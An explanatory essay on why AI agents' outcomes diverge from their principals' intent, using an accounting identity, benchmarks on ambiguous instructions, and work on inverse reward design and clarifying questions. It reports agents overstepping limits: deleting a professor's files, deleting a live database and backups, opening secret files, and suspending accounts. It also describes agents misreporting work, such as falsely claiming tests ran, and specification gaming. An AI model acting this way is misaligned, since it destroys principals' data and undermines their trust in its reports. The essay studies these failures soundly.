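# The gap between a principal's instruction and the outcome an agent achieves

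## Intent, instruction and outcome

When one party gives a task to another, the result can differ from what the first party wanted. Economists and lawyers have long studied this problem among employees, contractors and officials. It also arises with AI agents, software systems that plan and take actions on a computer with little supervision, which people often instruct in a sentence or two. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* (2026) describes a small case. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to renumber pages. Claude deleted his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes on constitutional law. The files were later recovered through Dropbox, a file-storage service.

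Baude was the *principal*, the party a task is done for, and Claude was the *agent*, the party that carries it out. This kind of AI agent consists mainly of a language model, which does the planning, and a *harness*, the software that gives the model tools and turns its output into actions. The *instruction* is what the principal communicates, which may be a sentence, a piece of code, or a reward function (a formula that scores an AI system's behaviour during training). The *intended outcome* is the end state the principal wants, including any limits on how the agent may get there. Baude presumably wanted new page numbers without losing his notes, though few people would think to mention the notes. The *achieved outcome* is the end state the agent produces, and the *report* is the agent's account of it.

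In some usage, a principal can itself be an agent, as when one AI system passes part of its task to another. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), however, reserve the term "principal" in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* for the human or organisation on whose authority an agent acts.

### An accounting identity

Suppose the principal can put a value on any outcome, and write that value as U. Let I be the intended outcome and A the achieved one. Between them stands a hypothetical outcome W, the state that would result if an agent carried out the instruction exactly as worded. Then:

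**U(I) − U(A) = [U(I) − U(W)] + [U(W) − U(A)]**

The left side is the whole gap between what the principal wanted and what the principal got. The first bracket is the *specification loss*, the value lost because following the instruction faithfully would not produce the intended outcome. The second is the *execution loss*, the value lost because the agent departs from the instruction.

This equation holds whatever the three values are, because U(W) appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so it cancels. No experiment could refute the equation, and it doesn't predict which loss is larger in practice.

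An intended outcome might be worth 100 to the principal, while the instruction as worded would yield 70. If the agent achieves 50, the specification loss is 30 and the execution loss is 20. If another agent given the same instruction notices the defect, works out what the principal wanted and achieves 90, its execution loss is 70 − 90, or −20. By departing from the wording, it recovers 20 of the 30 lost in the specification.

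| What the agent does with the instruction | Intended | As worded | Achieved | Specification loss | Execution loss | Whole gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls short of it | 100 | 70 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Follows it exactly | 100 | 70 | 70 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Repairs most of the defect | 100 | 70 | 90 | 30 | −20 | 10 |
| Repairs all of the defect | 100 | 70 | 100 | 30 | −30 | 0 |

Perfect obedience eliminates the execution loss but doesn't change the specification loss. In this example, a perfectly obedient agent reaches only 70. A principal who replaced the agent that reaches 90 with the obedient one would be 20 worse off.

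The two losses can also cancel completely, and then the principal cannot tell from the result that the instruction was flawed. The flaw shows up when a different agent receives the same instruction. A negative execution loss is not always a sign of good judgement, because an agent that misreads a bad instruction and gets a good result by luck has one too. If the instruction would already deliver the full 100, an agent that second-guesses it cannot improve the outcome and may well make it worse.

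Worries about literal obedience are much older than computers. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the myth of King Midas to introduce specification gaming, in which an agent satisfies the wording of an objective but misses its purpose. Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, then found that his food and drink did too. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) applied the worry to automation. He pointed out that a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity might bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before the owner learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In the terms above, the owner's loss is entirely specification loss.

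People issue instructions worth only 70 partly because they leave things out. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) describes a user's prompt as a "lossy projection" of the user's intent. The omissions it describes include requirements the user never stated, constraints the user took for granted, and alternatives the user had rejected without recording why. More effort would recover some of this, but probably not all of it. *Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2023) compares the problem to that of parties to a contract, who cannot foresee every contingency in their relationship, and of legislators, who cannot predict every circumstance in which a statute will apply.

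Clear wording does not guarantee the intended outcome either. Wiener's factory owner was clear about what he wanted the machines to do. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for the design of software specifications, has separate criteria for whether a specification is "well defined" (it states the required behaviour and constraints unambiguously) and whether it is "effective" (the resulting system solves the problem behind the change), and a specification can meet the first criterion but fail the second.

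All of these numbers depend on U, and there are reasons to be cautious about it. U is the principal's own valuation, so a gap of zero means only that the principal got what the principal wanted. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, observe that a system with a well-specified objective can still cause harm, for instance because its designer has malicious intentions. The date of the valuation also matters, since Baude's loss looked very different before and after the files turned up in Dropbox. If the principal can only rank outcomes, the signs of the two losses are meaningful but their sizes are not. Saying that the wording caused a larger loss than the execution requires a scale on which differences can be compared.

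### When the wording has no single outcome

The identity treats W as one definite outcome, but many instructions do not specify one. Reid and colleagues give the invented example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a trip to Sydney the following week, for a conference, with two nights in a hotel near the venue. The message does not give a departure airport or a class of travel. The booking system assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport, which is consistent with the message.

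An instruction like this is *underspecified*, meaning that even with its context, it leaves several materially different outcomes open. *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), a benchmark built on descriptions of research ideas, defines a specification as ambiguous when it contains a concrete term or procedure with several plausible interpretations, and as incomplete when a required component is absent. The contractor's message is incomplete by these definitions because it leaves out the airport, and ambiguous because it says "near the venue."

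For an underspecified instruction, W is a range. Suppose the bookings consistent with the message are worth between 40 and 95 to the contractor, the intended trip is worth 100, and the agent's booking is worth 50. Measured against the best permissible booking, the specification loss is 5 and the execution loss is 45. Measured against the worst, they are 60 and minus 10. The total gap is 50 in both cases, but the choice of benchmark changes how it is split between the two losses, and therefore how the blame appears to be shared.

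We can settle the split by convention, for example by defining W as what a competent stranger would do with the message, or as an average over the plausible readings. Such conventions are useful, but each is a decision about how much the agent should have worked out for itself, and people can reasonably disagree about that. In some cases, every sensible convention gives the same answer. A request to renumber pages does not include deleting a syllabus on any ordinary reading, so the harm to Baude belongs on the execution side.

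The identity is also hard to apply in practice, because only one of its three outcomes, the achieved one, ever exists. The intended outcome is in the principal's head, and W is a counterfactual. *AfterVibe* (2026) describes a procedure that comes close to measuring W for software. In its "regeneration test", a coding agent receives only the written specification of a code change and writes the change again from scratch. The new code is scored against conditions on behaviour that come from the original change. If the score is too low, a model uses the failed code to rewrite the specification and close the gap. After several rounds, the procedure keeps the specification that scored best.

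Testing the specification on a second agent is a sensible way to find specification loss, because that agent has no access to what the first one learned along the way. The test cannot isolate the loss completely, because the second agent has its own habits and may guess a missing detail correctly or mishandle a clear passage. The rewriting prompt nevertheless directs the model to look for the fault in the specification. Repeating the test with several different agents would better show how much the results vary and how much of each failure comes from the text.

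### Reporting error

The identity contains no term for what the agent tells the principal. *Reporting error*, the difference between the achieved outcome and the agent's account of it, is a separate quantity. If the principal intends an outcome worth 100 and the agent achieves one worth 50 but describes one worth 100, the reporting error is 50. The gap between the intended and achieved outcomes is also 50, and would be the same if the agent had told the truth.

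The principal's next step depends on what they believe the work is worth. A principal who knows it is worth 50 can send it back, finish it by hand or accept it, but one who believes it is worth 100 will probably build on it. Underdelivery, in which an agent does less than a clear and feasible instruction asked for, is an execution loss whether or not the agent admits it, but it does considerably more harm when the agent reports the job as finished.

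A bad outcome and a false report can occur separately. Tom's Hardware quotes a message in which Claude told Baude, "I deleted your files through my own carelessness". The message was accurate about the deletion, but the loss was still severe. Conversely, an agent can do flawless work but claim to have run tests that it never ran. The principal may value the actual and described results equally, in which case comparing their values under U would show no error. It is therefore safer to check a report against the record of the agent's actions than to rely on the value of the result.

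### Two earlier divisions

AI safety researchers already had a three-part division of the problem, which goes back to Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini of the AI laboratory DeepMind. Their post opened the laboratory's safety research blog in September 2018 (Vika, 2018, *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*). Rudner and Toner explain the division with a robot that has to move a mug. The *ideal specification* is a hypothetical description of everything the designer wants, which here is for the robot to move the mug from one place to another within a certain time without breaking it or anything else. The *design specification* is what the designer builds in, perhaps a formula that rewards keeping a distance from other objects and penalises slowness or putting the mug in the wrong place. The *revealed specification* is the robot's observed behaviour. This formula has no penalty for damaging the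 mug, so a robot could deliver a cracked one to the right spot on time without lowering its score.

The ideal, design and revealed specifications map fairly closely onto the identity. Specification loss arises between the first two, and execution loss between the last two. Engineers similarly distinguish validation, which checks a design against real needs, from verification, which checks the product against the design. The distinction also applies well beyond machine learning. Alexander (2018), in *AI and safety*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, remarked that the problem is not even peculiar to software. In an office example from Rudner and Toner, managers who want employees to understand a topic require them to attend a yearly training session, which the employees sit through but mostly ignore. If the rule required only attendance, the employees have fully complied, and all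 of the loss is specification loss.

The DeepMind terms name three descriptions, while the identity compares the values of three outcomes. Descriptions can match or differ, but they don't have sizes that add up or cancel. The older DeepMind scheme therefore has no natural way to classify an agent that reaches 90 on an instruction worth 70. The agent's revealed specification departs from the design specification, which sounds like a fault even though the principal would have wanted that departure.

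Reid and colleagues use a more recent term, "specification-execution gap", for the difference between what the writer of an instruction had in mind and how the agent interprets it while working, although the name suggests a gap between instruction and outcome. They list it among the conditions that make failures more likely when several AI agents work together. In their account, it arises whenever an agent's reasoning during a task shapes its behaviour in ways that a specification written beforehand cannot fully constrain, and it can lead agents to act outside their authority or to coordinate badly.

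This gap is between the principal's intention and the agent's interpretation. It arises when the agent reads a badly worded instruction literally, which is a specification loss, or misreads a well-worded one, which is an execution loss. An agent that understands the principal perfectly but abandons the job halfway produces no such gap, despite a large execution loss. Neither does an agent that works out the purpose behind a defective instruction. A single broad term may be enough for an organisation that wants a list of warning signs, but it is less useful for choosing a remedy. Rewriting the instruction does little about an agent that misreads clear instructions, or one that has its own reasons to do less than it was asked, a problem economists study under agency costs.

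## When an instruction is ambiguous or incomplete

Some of the gap between what a principal wants and what an agent delivers exists before the agent acts, because the instruction leaves something open. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites linguistic research that treats such underspecification as a common feature of human language. People mostly cope by drawing on what they know about the speaker.

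Whether an instruction leaves too much open depends on more than its wording. In *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, She, Liang and Kang (2026) describe a user who tells an agent to "handle" a request, which could mean paying it, rejecting it or telling the user about it. The agent pays some overdue tickets. The same word might have been enough if the user had a standing rule to pay every fine on the day it arrives.

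*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), like the IdeaAMBIG benchmark, distinguishes ambiguous wording from missing information. Either problem can affect any of three parts of an instruction. The *goal* is the final state or product the principal wants. The *context* is the information needed to produce it, such as which files, people or systems are involved. The *constraints* are limits on how the agent may work, including what it may open, what needs approval and what it must leave alone.

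Suppose someone wants a friend to order a lemon cake from Hill's bakery for Maya's birthday on Saturday, without Maya or her family finding out. The request could fall short in six ways:

| Gap | What the friend hears | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous goal | "Can you sort out Maya's cake?" | Whether to order it, bake it or pick it up |
| Missing goal | "It's Maya's birthday on Saturday, and Hill's does lemon cakes." | What the friend is supposed to do |
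| Ambiguous context | "Order a lemon cake from the bakery on Mill Road for Saturday." | Which bakery, if Mill Road has two |
| Missing context | "Order a lemon cake for Maya." | Which bakery, and for which day |
| Ambiguous constraint | "Order the cake from Hill's for Saturday, and keep it quiet." | Whether the friend may ask Maya's sister about allergies |
| Missing constraint | "Order a lemon cake from Hill's for Maya's birthday on Saturday." | Nothing, as far as the friend can tell |

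The last request seems complete. A friend who hears it might call Maya to check that she likes lemon, and would have no reason to think the call was a mistake.

### What AM-Bench found

Huang and colleagues built AM-Bench to measure how these six gaps affect AI agents. They adapted 48 tasks from two earlier benchmarks, including setting directory permissions, transcribing audio and writing reports from access logs. Each task has one complete version and six degraded ones, which an AI model drafted and the researchers reviewed. In the complete version of one task, the agent must report the number of lines in a file. In the version with an ambiguous goal, it must provide "a suitable summary" of the file. The version with a missing goal includes the file's location and some restrictions but no task.

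The researchers ran five models in each of four harnesses, with three attempts at every version of every task, for 20,160 runs in total. They scored *completion* by checking the output and the required steps, and *compliance* by checking the log of the agent's actions against the restrictions in the complete version. A run succeeded only if it passed both checks. They also counted tokens, the small units of text that a model processes, to measure cost.

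| Version of the task | Completion (%) | Compliance (%) | Success (%) | Tokens per run (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | 106.9 |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 126.7 |
| Missing goal | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 119.5 |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 181.1 |
| Missing context | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 166.0 |
| Ambiguous constraint | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 125.9 |
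| Missing constraint | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 138.1 |

Unclear goals cut completion by 57.2 percentage points, averaged over the two forms. In most of these runs, the agent broke no restrictions but did not produce what the principal had in mind. Some of the drop reflects proper behaviour, since an agent that stops to ask what the principal wants has not completed the task.

Unclear context lowered completion almost as much, by 51.3 points, and raised token use the most, by about 66,600 per run. Huang and colleagues suggest that agents may have spent much of the extra effort finding and comparing possible sources.

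Unclear constraints, by contrast, lowered completion by only 2.1 points but lowered compliance by 73.0. When the constraints were missing altogether, agents finished slightly more often than with the complete instruction, but every finished run broke at least one constraint.

A principal who inspects only the finished work cannot see whether the agent broke a restriction along the way. In the access-log task, one of the DeepSeek models wrote twelve reports across two harnesses, six from the complete instruction and six from the version with ambiguous constraints. All twelve reports were byte-for-byte identical, yet the agent had broken a restriction in four of the six runs with ambiguous constraints and in one of the six with the complete instruction. In one run, it had opened a security file containing secret material.

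An unclear goal often leads to a visible failure, so the principal can rephrase the request and try again. But an agent that misunderstands a constraint can break it and still produce a good report, which gives the principal no reason to look further. Even if the report is the same as it would have been otherwise, the agent hasn't achieved the intended outcome, because that included respecting the constraint.

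### How much of this is the agent's fault?

The success rate of zero for missing constraints is weak evidence about the agents' judgement, because Huang and colleagues scored every run against the restrictions in the complete version, including those the agent had never seen. In some tasks, the wording also encouraged the violation. The complete version of a meeting-scheduling task forbids the agent to open protected profiles or validation packets, and the tool descriptions warn that these contain private data and credentials. The version with missing constraints removes the prohibition and the warning, and tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful" before it finishes.

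An agent could easily fail this test while doing as it was told, so the loss is specification loss. The score of zero is better read as a measure of how much the principal loses by not mentioning a restriction. It is still useful, because principals do forget to mention restrictions.

Limits that agents could have discovered are a better test of their judgement. *BARC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on ordinary work requests where the limit is stated somewhere in their surroundings, can be inferred from them, or follows from a social norm, such as keeping personal information out of a message to a wide audience. Agents usually found the evidence that set the limit, but when the limit was a social norm, they often complied with the request anyway. Better disclosure of limits would therefore probably not remove the whole problem.

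Agents also exceed unstated limits outside the laboratory. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of reported incidents, describes agents that took consequential actions when asked for information, and others that acted on people or matters the request did not cover.

In AM-Bench, strong performance on complete instructions was a poor guide to performance on degraded ones. The two GPT models had the highest success rates on the complete versions but ranked fourth and fifth of the five models when averaged over the six degraded versions. The effect of the harness depended on the model. Switching from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised one DeepSeek model's average success on the degraded versions by 8.6 points and lowered one GPT model's by 8.1. A principal choosing an agent for loosely worded work would learn more from testing the model and harness together on such work than from their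 score on well-specified tasks.

### What questions could recover

Agents in AM-Bench could ask for clarification, but nobody answered. Huang and colleagues instead estimated what answers might have been worth. They used a language model to find the runs containing an explicit request for information or permission, and audited its labels. They then replaced the result of each of these runs with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task:

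**J′ = (1 − C) × J + C × F**

J is 1 if the original run succeeded and 0 if it failed. C is 1 if the agent asked for clarification and 0 otherwise. F is the success rate across the three matching runs with the complete instruction, and J′ is the estimated result. If an agent asks which file to use and then fails, but succeeded in two of its three runs with the complete instruction, J is 0 and J′ is 2/3. If the agent doesn't ask for clarification, J′ equals J. The estimated gain is the average of J′ − J over all runs.

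| Gap | Runs with a question (%) | Observed success (%) | Estimated success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous goal | 13.2 | 25.0 | 31.6 |
| Missing goal | 31.8 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Ambiguous context | 11.7 | 27.8 | 34.4 |
| Missing context | 15.6 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Ambiguous constraint | 5.8 | 33.7 | 36.8 |
| Missing constraint | 4.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

The largest gain is for missing goals, where agents asked questions most often. The gain for missing constraints is small because agents rarely asked about them. In the few runs where they did, the method raises success from zero to 64.8%. Agents may have asked less often about missing constraints because a request that lacks one often looks complete.

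The estimate is generous in some respects. It assumes that an answer supplies everything in the complete version, but someone who asks about a file would normally hear only about that file. It also ignores any restriction the agent broke before asking. The matching token estimate leaves out the tokens used before the question and in the exchange itself.

In another respect, the estimate may be too low, because it counts only the questions that agents asked in these four harnesses. Agents asked questions in 26.6% of the degraded runs in NullClaw, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. A harness that made asking easier might produce more questions and a larger gain. The estimate is therefore most useful for showing which gaps agents tend to notice, and it doesn't show when a question is worth the interruption.

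### Experiments with answers

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed pieces of information from tasks in existing benchmarks, then ran agents on the results to see whether each omission mattered. Agents can question a simulated user, a language model that knows the original task and answers only about what the researchers removed. The collection has 285 of these degraded tasks, and a model passes a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

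On tasks from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, the average pass rate across models was 96% with complete instructions, 44% with information removed, and 73% when agents could ask questions about what was missing. On tasks from TheAgentCompany, which simulates work at a software firm, the corresponding rates were 66%, 30%, and only 37%. Agents often asked compound questions or failed to ask about something they needed to know. These results suggest that AM-Bench's assumption of full recovery is too optimistic. They also suggest that the low question rates in AM-Bench are not a fixed property of agents, because models with an explicit tool for asking used it in 50% to 97% of their MCP-Atlas runs.

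LHAW cannot confirm AM-Bench's result on constraints, because Pu and colleagues use "constraint" for thresholds, filters and methods, such as a budget or a date range, whereas AM-Bench uses it mainly for permissions. LHAW also discards an omission if it leaves a valid new task that agents consistently complete. In their example, a request for all users in a certain age range loses the age range and becomes a request for every user. Excluding such cases is sensible because the agent has done what the new request says, but they closely resemble a missing constraint in everyday use.

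The two studies differ on whether missing or vague information is worse. In AM-Bench, success was lower when information was missing than when it was ambiguous, for all three parts of the instruction. Pu and colleagues tested one model on 233 degraded tasks and found a pass rate of 29.6% when a detail was deleted and 19.2% when it was replaced with a vague phrase. They suggest that a phrase such as "the file" can lead an agent to a confident wrong assumption, while a deleted detail may be easier to notice.

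Both results could be right. LHAW changes a few selected details, while AM-Bench's missing versions can remove a whole goal or set of restrictions, and sometimes rewrite the tool descriptions too. How much information is removed and how easy the gap is to notice may well matter more than whether the instruction is vague or leaves the information out.

### Acting on the wrong thing

In AM-Bench, agents with unclear context still complied with the restrictions in more than 90% of runs, but *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that this kind of gap, though wasteful, is fairly safe. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, covers 69 kinds of routine software maintenance, such as deleting an old branch of code or restarting a service. The researchers kept each task's environment and correct action fixed and changed only the wording of the instruction, varying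 how clearly it stated the action, how precisely it identified the target, and whether it placed the work on a contained system or on a shared one where a mistake would spread. This gave 2,208 instructions, which they tested on five combinations of model and harness with permission prompts switched off.

In runs where agents acted, they changed the wrong object or went beyond the necessary scope 55.8% to 67.8% of the time, depending on the combination. Across all runs, including those where the agent did not act, the range was 27.0% to 46.3%.

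Vagueness about the target mattered most. Among runs where the agent acted, the share with a correct and properly limited action fell from 67.9% when the instruction named a unique target to 8.6% when it was vaguest about the target. Vagueness about the action lowered that share less, from 50.9% to 29.4%. The possible damage had almost no effect on whether agents acted, which they did in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% of runs on shared ones.

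Much of the apparent conflict with AM-Bench comes from the scoring. Ji and colleagues count any action on an unintended object as a violation, whereas AM-Bench checks only whether the agent complied with the task's restrictions. If an agent works from the wrong source, AM-Bench may count that as a failed task rather than a violation. The stricter rule seems more appropriate for maintenance work, because deleting the wrong thing may be irreversible. Ji and colleagues cite the PocketOS incident of 2026, in which an agent reportedly working on a test environment deleted the company's live database and its backups, disrupting car-rental businesses that relied on it.

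UnderSpecBench accepts only one action as correct for each task, so its scoring may penalise a defensible alternative. The agents lacked the knowledge of an organisation that a human operator would use to identify the target, and they had no human approving their commands. Ji and colleagues treat the rates as a stress test of unsupervised agents, not as a forecast of accidents.

One way to detect an unclear instruction is to have a model attempt the same task several times and compare the answers, since differences may show that the model is uncertain. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) finds that this often fails for programming tasks, because models settle on a single reading of many unclear descriptions and repeat it. In those cases, agreement between attempts is not evidence that the instruction was clear.

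A principal also cannot solve the problem by writing everything down. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested 60 plausible requirements across three tasks and found that models could often guess the unstated ones, though inconsistently. Putting all the requirements into one prompt lowered performance, because the models had trouble following long and complex instructions. It may be better to focus the prompt on the details that agents guess badly, which the evidence above suggests include the exact target and the restrictions.

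### Instructions that change during the work

An instruction can also become incomplete after it is given. Agents on long jobs often replace the earlier conversation with a summary, and *The Missing Boundary* (2026) describes summaries that kept the goal but dropped a prohibition. In one test, two models received the same defective summary of a job reviewing abusive accounts. One asked for approval before acting, while the other suspended five accounts. Parts of an instruction can also be lost when one agent passes it to another.

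Sometimes the principal changes the instruction. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a benchmark called IntentFlux, which turns tasks with checkable answers into conversations. A simulated user adds requirements, replaces some and withdraws others, then asks for the final answer. For example, the user might ask for a program in one language and later switch to another. The researchers keep a withdrawn requirement in the test only if obeying it would change the grade, so an agent that follows it loses marks.

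Their most informative experiment tested one model, Qwen3.5-122B, on three versions of the same 125 tasks. The model scored an average of 0.778 when it received the final requirements in a single message, and 0.469 in conversations where the user revised the requirements.

Conversation length alone accounts for only about a seventh of this drop. In the third version, which tests the effect of length, the user states the final requirements in the first message and then spends the rest of the conversation confirming that nothing has changed. These conversations had the same number of turns as the ones with revisions, and a similar amount of text from the user. The score was 0.734, a drop of 0.044, compared with a drop of 0.309 when the user revised the requirements.

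This doesn't show that revision caused all of the remaining drop. Some of it may have come from the model having to assemble the requirements from several messages, since the long conversation without revisions gave it every requirement at once. The 21 mathematics problems were an exception. On those, the model scored 0.667 in both kinds of long conversation, compared with 0.952 for a single message, so the long conversation lowered the score even without revision.

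The pattern held across eight models, whose share of fully correct answers was between 57.6% and 64.0% with a single message and between 18.4% and 26.4% in the conversations with the most revisions. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) tested nine models on conversations in which the user gradually revealed details, revised them and switched tasks. GPT-5.5's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 99.0% to 80.5%. On programming tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 86% to 84%, while three models fell to zero. At least some of those zeros occurred because GPT-5.1 and others reached the test's limit on tool calls before finishing.

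Losses of this kind count mainly as execution losses in the accounting identity, because the conversation contains everything needed to work out the final instruction. An audit recovered the intended requirements for 95% of the IntentFlux test tasks. An agent that was never told about a restriction has much less information to work from.

Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce the loss by having a model keep a list of the requirements still in force. On one set of revised conversations, this raised the average score from 0.367 to 0.467. A perfectly accurate list raised it to 0.549, still well below the 0.778 for a single message, so mistakes in keeping track explain only part of the loss. In a separate comparison, plain recaps of the conversation did about as well as the list, so the improvement may not come from the list format itself.

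Restating all the final requirements at the end of a revised conversation is a simpler remedy that also looked promising in a test where the agent had to act through live tools. The agent's average score was 0.697 when it received the final requirements directly and 0.594 when the user arrived at them through revisions. When the user then restated them all, the score was 0.720. The test covered only one model on 100 tasks, but restating the request takes a principal very little effort.

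## Inferring what the principal meant, and asking

Restating a request helps only if the principal realises that something needs restating. Otherwise the agent has to work out what the principal meant, or ask. Both approaches treat the instruction as evidence of what the principal wants, not as a complete statement of it. Baude didn't mention his lecture notes, for instance, but that doesn't mean he was willing to lose them.

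### Inverse reward design and assistance games

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gave this idea a mathematical form for robots that take their instructions as reward functions. In its example, an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where it can. She expects it to encounter only grass and dirt, and writes a reward function that works well on both. The robot then encounters lava, which the function doesn't penalize. If the robot takes the function literally, it will drive into the lava if that is the shortest way.

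The method starts from an assumption about how people write reward functions. Alice is more likely to write a particular function if it produces behaviour she would really value in the situations she has in mind. In symbols, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

**P(written | true) ∝ exp(β × V)**

The true reward function captures what Alice wants, and the written one is what she gives the robot. V is how well a robot following the written function would do by the standard of the true one, in the situations she was designing for. The number β expresses how good a designer she is. The robot then reasons backwards with Bayes' rule, which combines this likelihood with its prior belief about what Alice might want:

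**P(true | written) ∝ P(written | true) × P(true)**

Suppose there are two candidates for the true reward, one in which Alice doesn't mind lava and one in which she minds it a lot. Her test ground had no lava, so the reward function she wrote would have worked equally well there in either case. The robot therefore learns nothing about lava from the function and should keep its prior belief. It does learn something about grass, because a function that got grass wrong would have produced bad behaviour on the test ground.

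The robot must also decide how to act on its uncertainty. Suppose a short cut across the lava saves 3 points but loses 100 if Alice minds the lava, and the robot puts the chance that she minds at 2%. The expected loss is 2 points, less than the 3 saved, so a robot that maximises the average result takes the short cut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot sample reward functions that might be the true one and choose the route whose lowest score across the sample was highest. If the sample includes a reward function that penalises lava, the robot goes round.

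On small grid maps, this robot reliably avoided lava when its sensors could identify lava. When they couldn't, it did about as well using raw sensor readings, but worse when software first sorted the readings into the known types of terrain. The same caution would make it avoid a pot of gold that nobody had mentioned, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would fix this. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that asks the designer to choose between reward functions and selects the most informative comparisons. It substantially outperformed the original method in new environments.

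The inference depends on knowing which situations the designer had in mind, but someone who types a sentence to an AI agent rarely records them. The agent has to guess, much as people do in conversation. We take "some of the apples are red" to mean that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would normally have said so.

In an *assistance game*, the human can help the robot infer what they want. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines this as a game in which a human and a robot both act and receive the same reward, but only the human knows what the reward depends on. Both therefore gain when the human teaches the robot what it depends on.

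In one of their examples, the human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the human values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Working alone, the human would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that saw this would probably infer a strong preference for paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If the human instead makes one of each, the pair is worth 1.00, which is 0.04 less. But a robot that understands the signal will then make 50 of each, worth 50, which is 3.2 more than the 90 paperclips.

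Early studies of these games mostly allowed about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (2025) extended them to an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient learning methods for a repeated version. The shared reward is still a strong assumption, because it means that misalignment within the game can arise only from what the robot doesn't know. The game doesn't address how to get a real agent to care only about the principal's reward.

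### When to ask and when to act

Suppose a manager tells an agent to "clean up the old reports", which could mean archiving them or deleting them. The loss is 10 if the agent archives reports she wanted deleted, and 100 if it deletes reports she wanted archived. Asking her carries a loss of 3, mostly in her time, and we can assume she answers correctly. If p is the probability that she means "archive", the expected loss is 10 × (1 − p) from archiving, 100 × p from deleting, and 3 from asking.

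| Chance that she means "archive" | Loss from archiving | Loss from deleting | Loss from asking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 80 | 3 | Archive |
| 20% | 8 | 20 | 3 | Ask |
| 1% | 9.9 | 1 | 3 | Delete |

With these costs, the agent should archive without asking if it is more than 70% sure that she means "archive". To delete without asking, it should be more than 97% sure that she means "delete".

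Whether the agent should ask depends on the stakes as well as the ambiguity. If the chance of "archive" is still 20% but a backup reduces the loss for a wrong deletion from 100 to 5, deleting now has an expected loss of 1, so the agent should go ahead. Suppose instead that the chance of "archive" is still 80%, but the reports contain personal data the company must erase, and failing to delete them would mean a loss of 50. Archiving now has an expected loss of 10, so the agent should ask, although it is as sure of her meaning as before.

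A question can also be worth more when the agent is fairly sure of the meaning than when it is most uncertain. With the original losses, an answer is worth most when the chance that the principal meant "archive" is about 9%, because archiving and deleting then both have an expected loss of about 9. At 50%, the agent could archive with an expected loss of only 5.

Agents do not seem to weigh the stakes this way by default. The coding agents in UnderSpecBench acted about as often on shared systems as on contained ones, where a mistake would do less damage. The calculation also needs sensible probabilities. An agent that wrongly puts the chance that the principal meant "archive" at 80% will not ask, and models often settle confidently on one reading of an unclear request.

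Questions also become less useful when an agent asks too many. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that asking for consent to every decision would probably fail as cookie banners have, by making people used to the requests without making them better informed. A manager who approves every request without reading it spends little time on each one, but her approvals tell the agent little about what she wants. Sometimes the agent can instead make a mistake easier to reverse. It could archive the reports and tell her so, and she could then order the deletion in a short reply.

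### Training agents to ask

Pranav, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question much as in the example, as the best result the agent can expect after an answer minus the best it can expect without one. To teach a model to ask valuable questions, they took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details from each, and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request for an image. They then had a small language model, Qwen3-8B, question a simulated user who knew the full description, and rewarded the model for the share of missing details it recovered.

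When the model could ask one question per missing detail, it recovered 27.7% of the details before training and 78.2% after. When it had to guess instead, it recovered 14.8% before and 13.6% after, so the improvement came from the questions.

The training also helped with real people. Across 456 rounds, 76 participants described a picture they could see, then answered questions for as long as they liked. They answered an average of 2.81 questions per round from the trained model and 4.90 from the untrained one, and the trained model's images were somewhat closer to the picture. Its questions were longer and drew longer answers, but its rounds took less time on average, at 440 seconds compared with 534.

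The model learned what to ask better than it learned when to stop asking. In simulations where it could choose when to stop, it stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less. Training also rewarded every missing detail equally, so the model got no practice with cases like the old reports, where one mistake is ten times as bad as the other.

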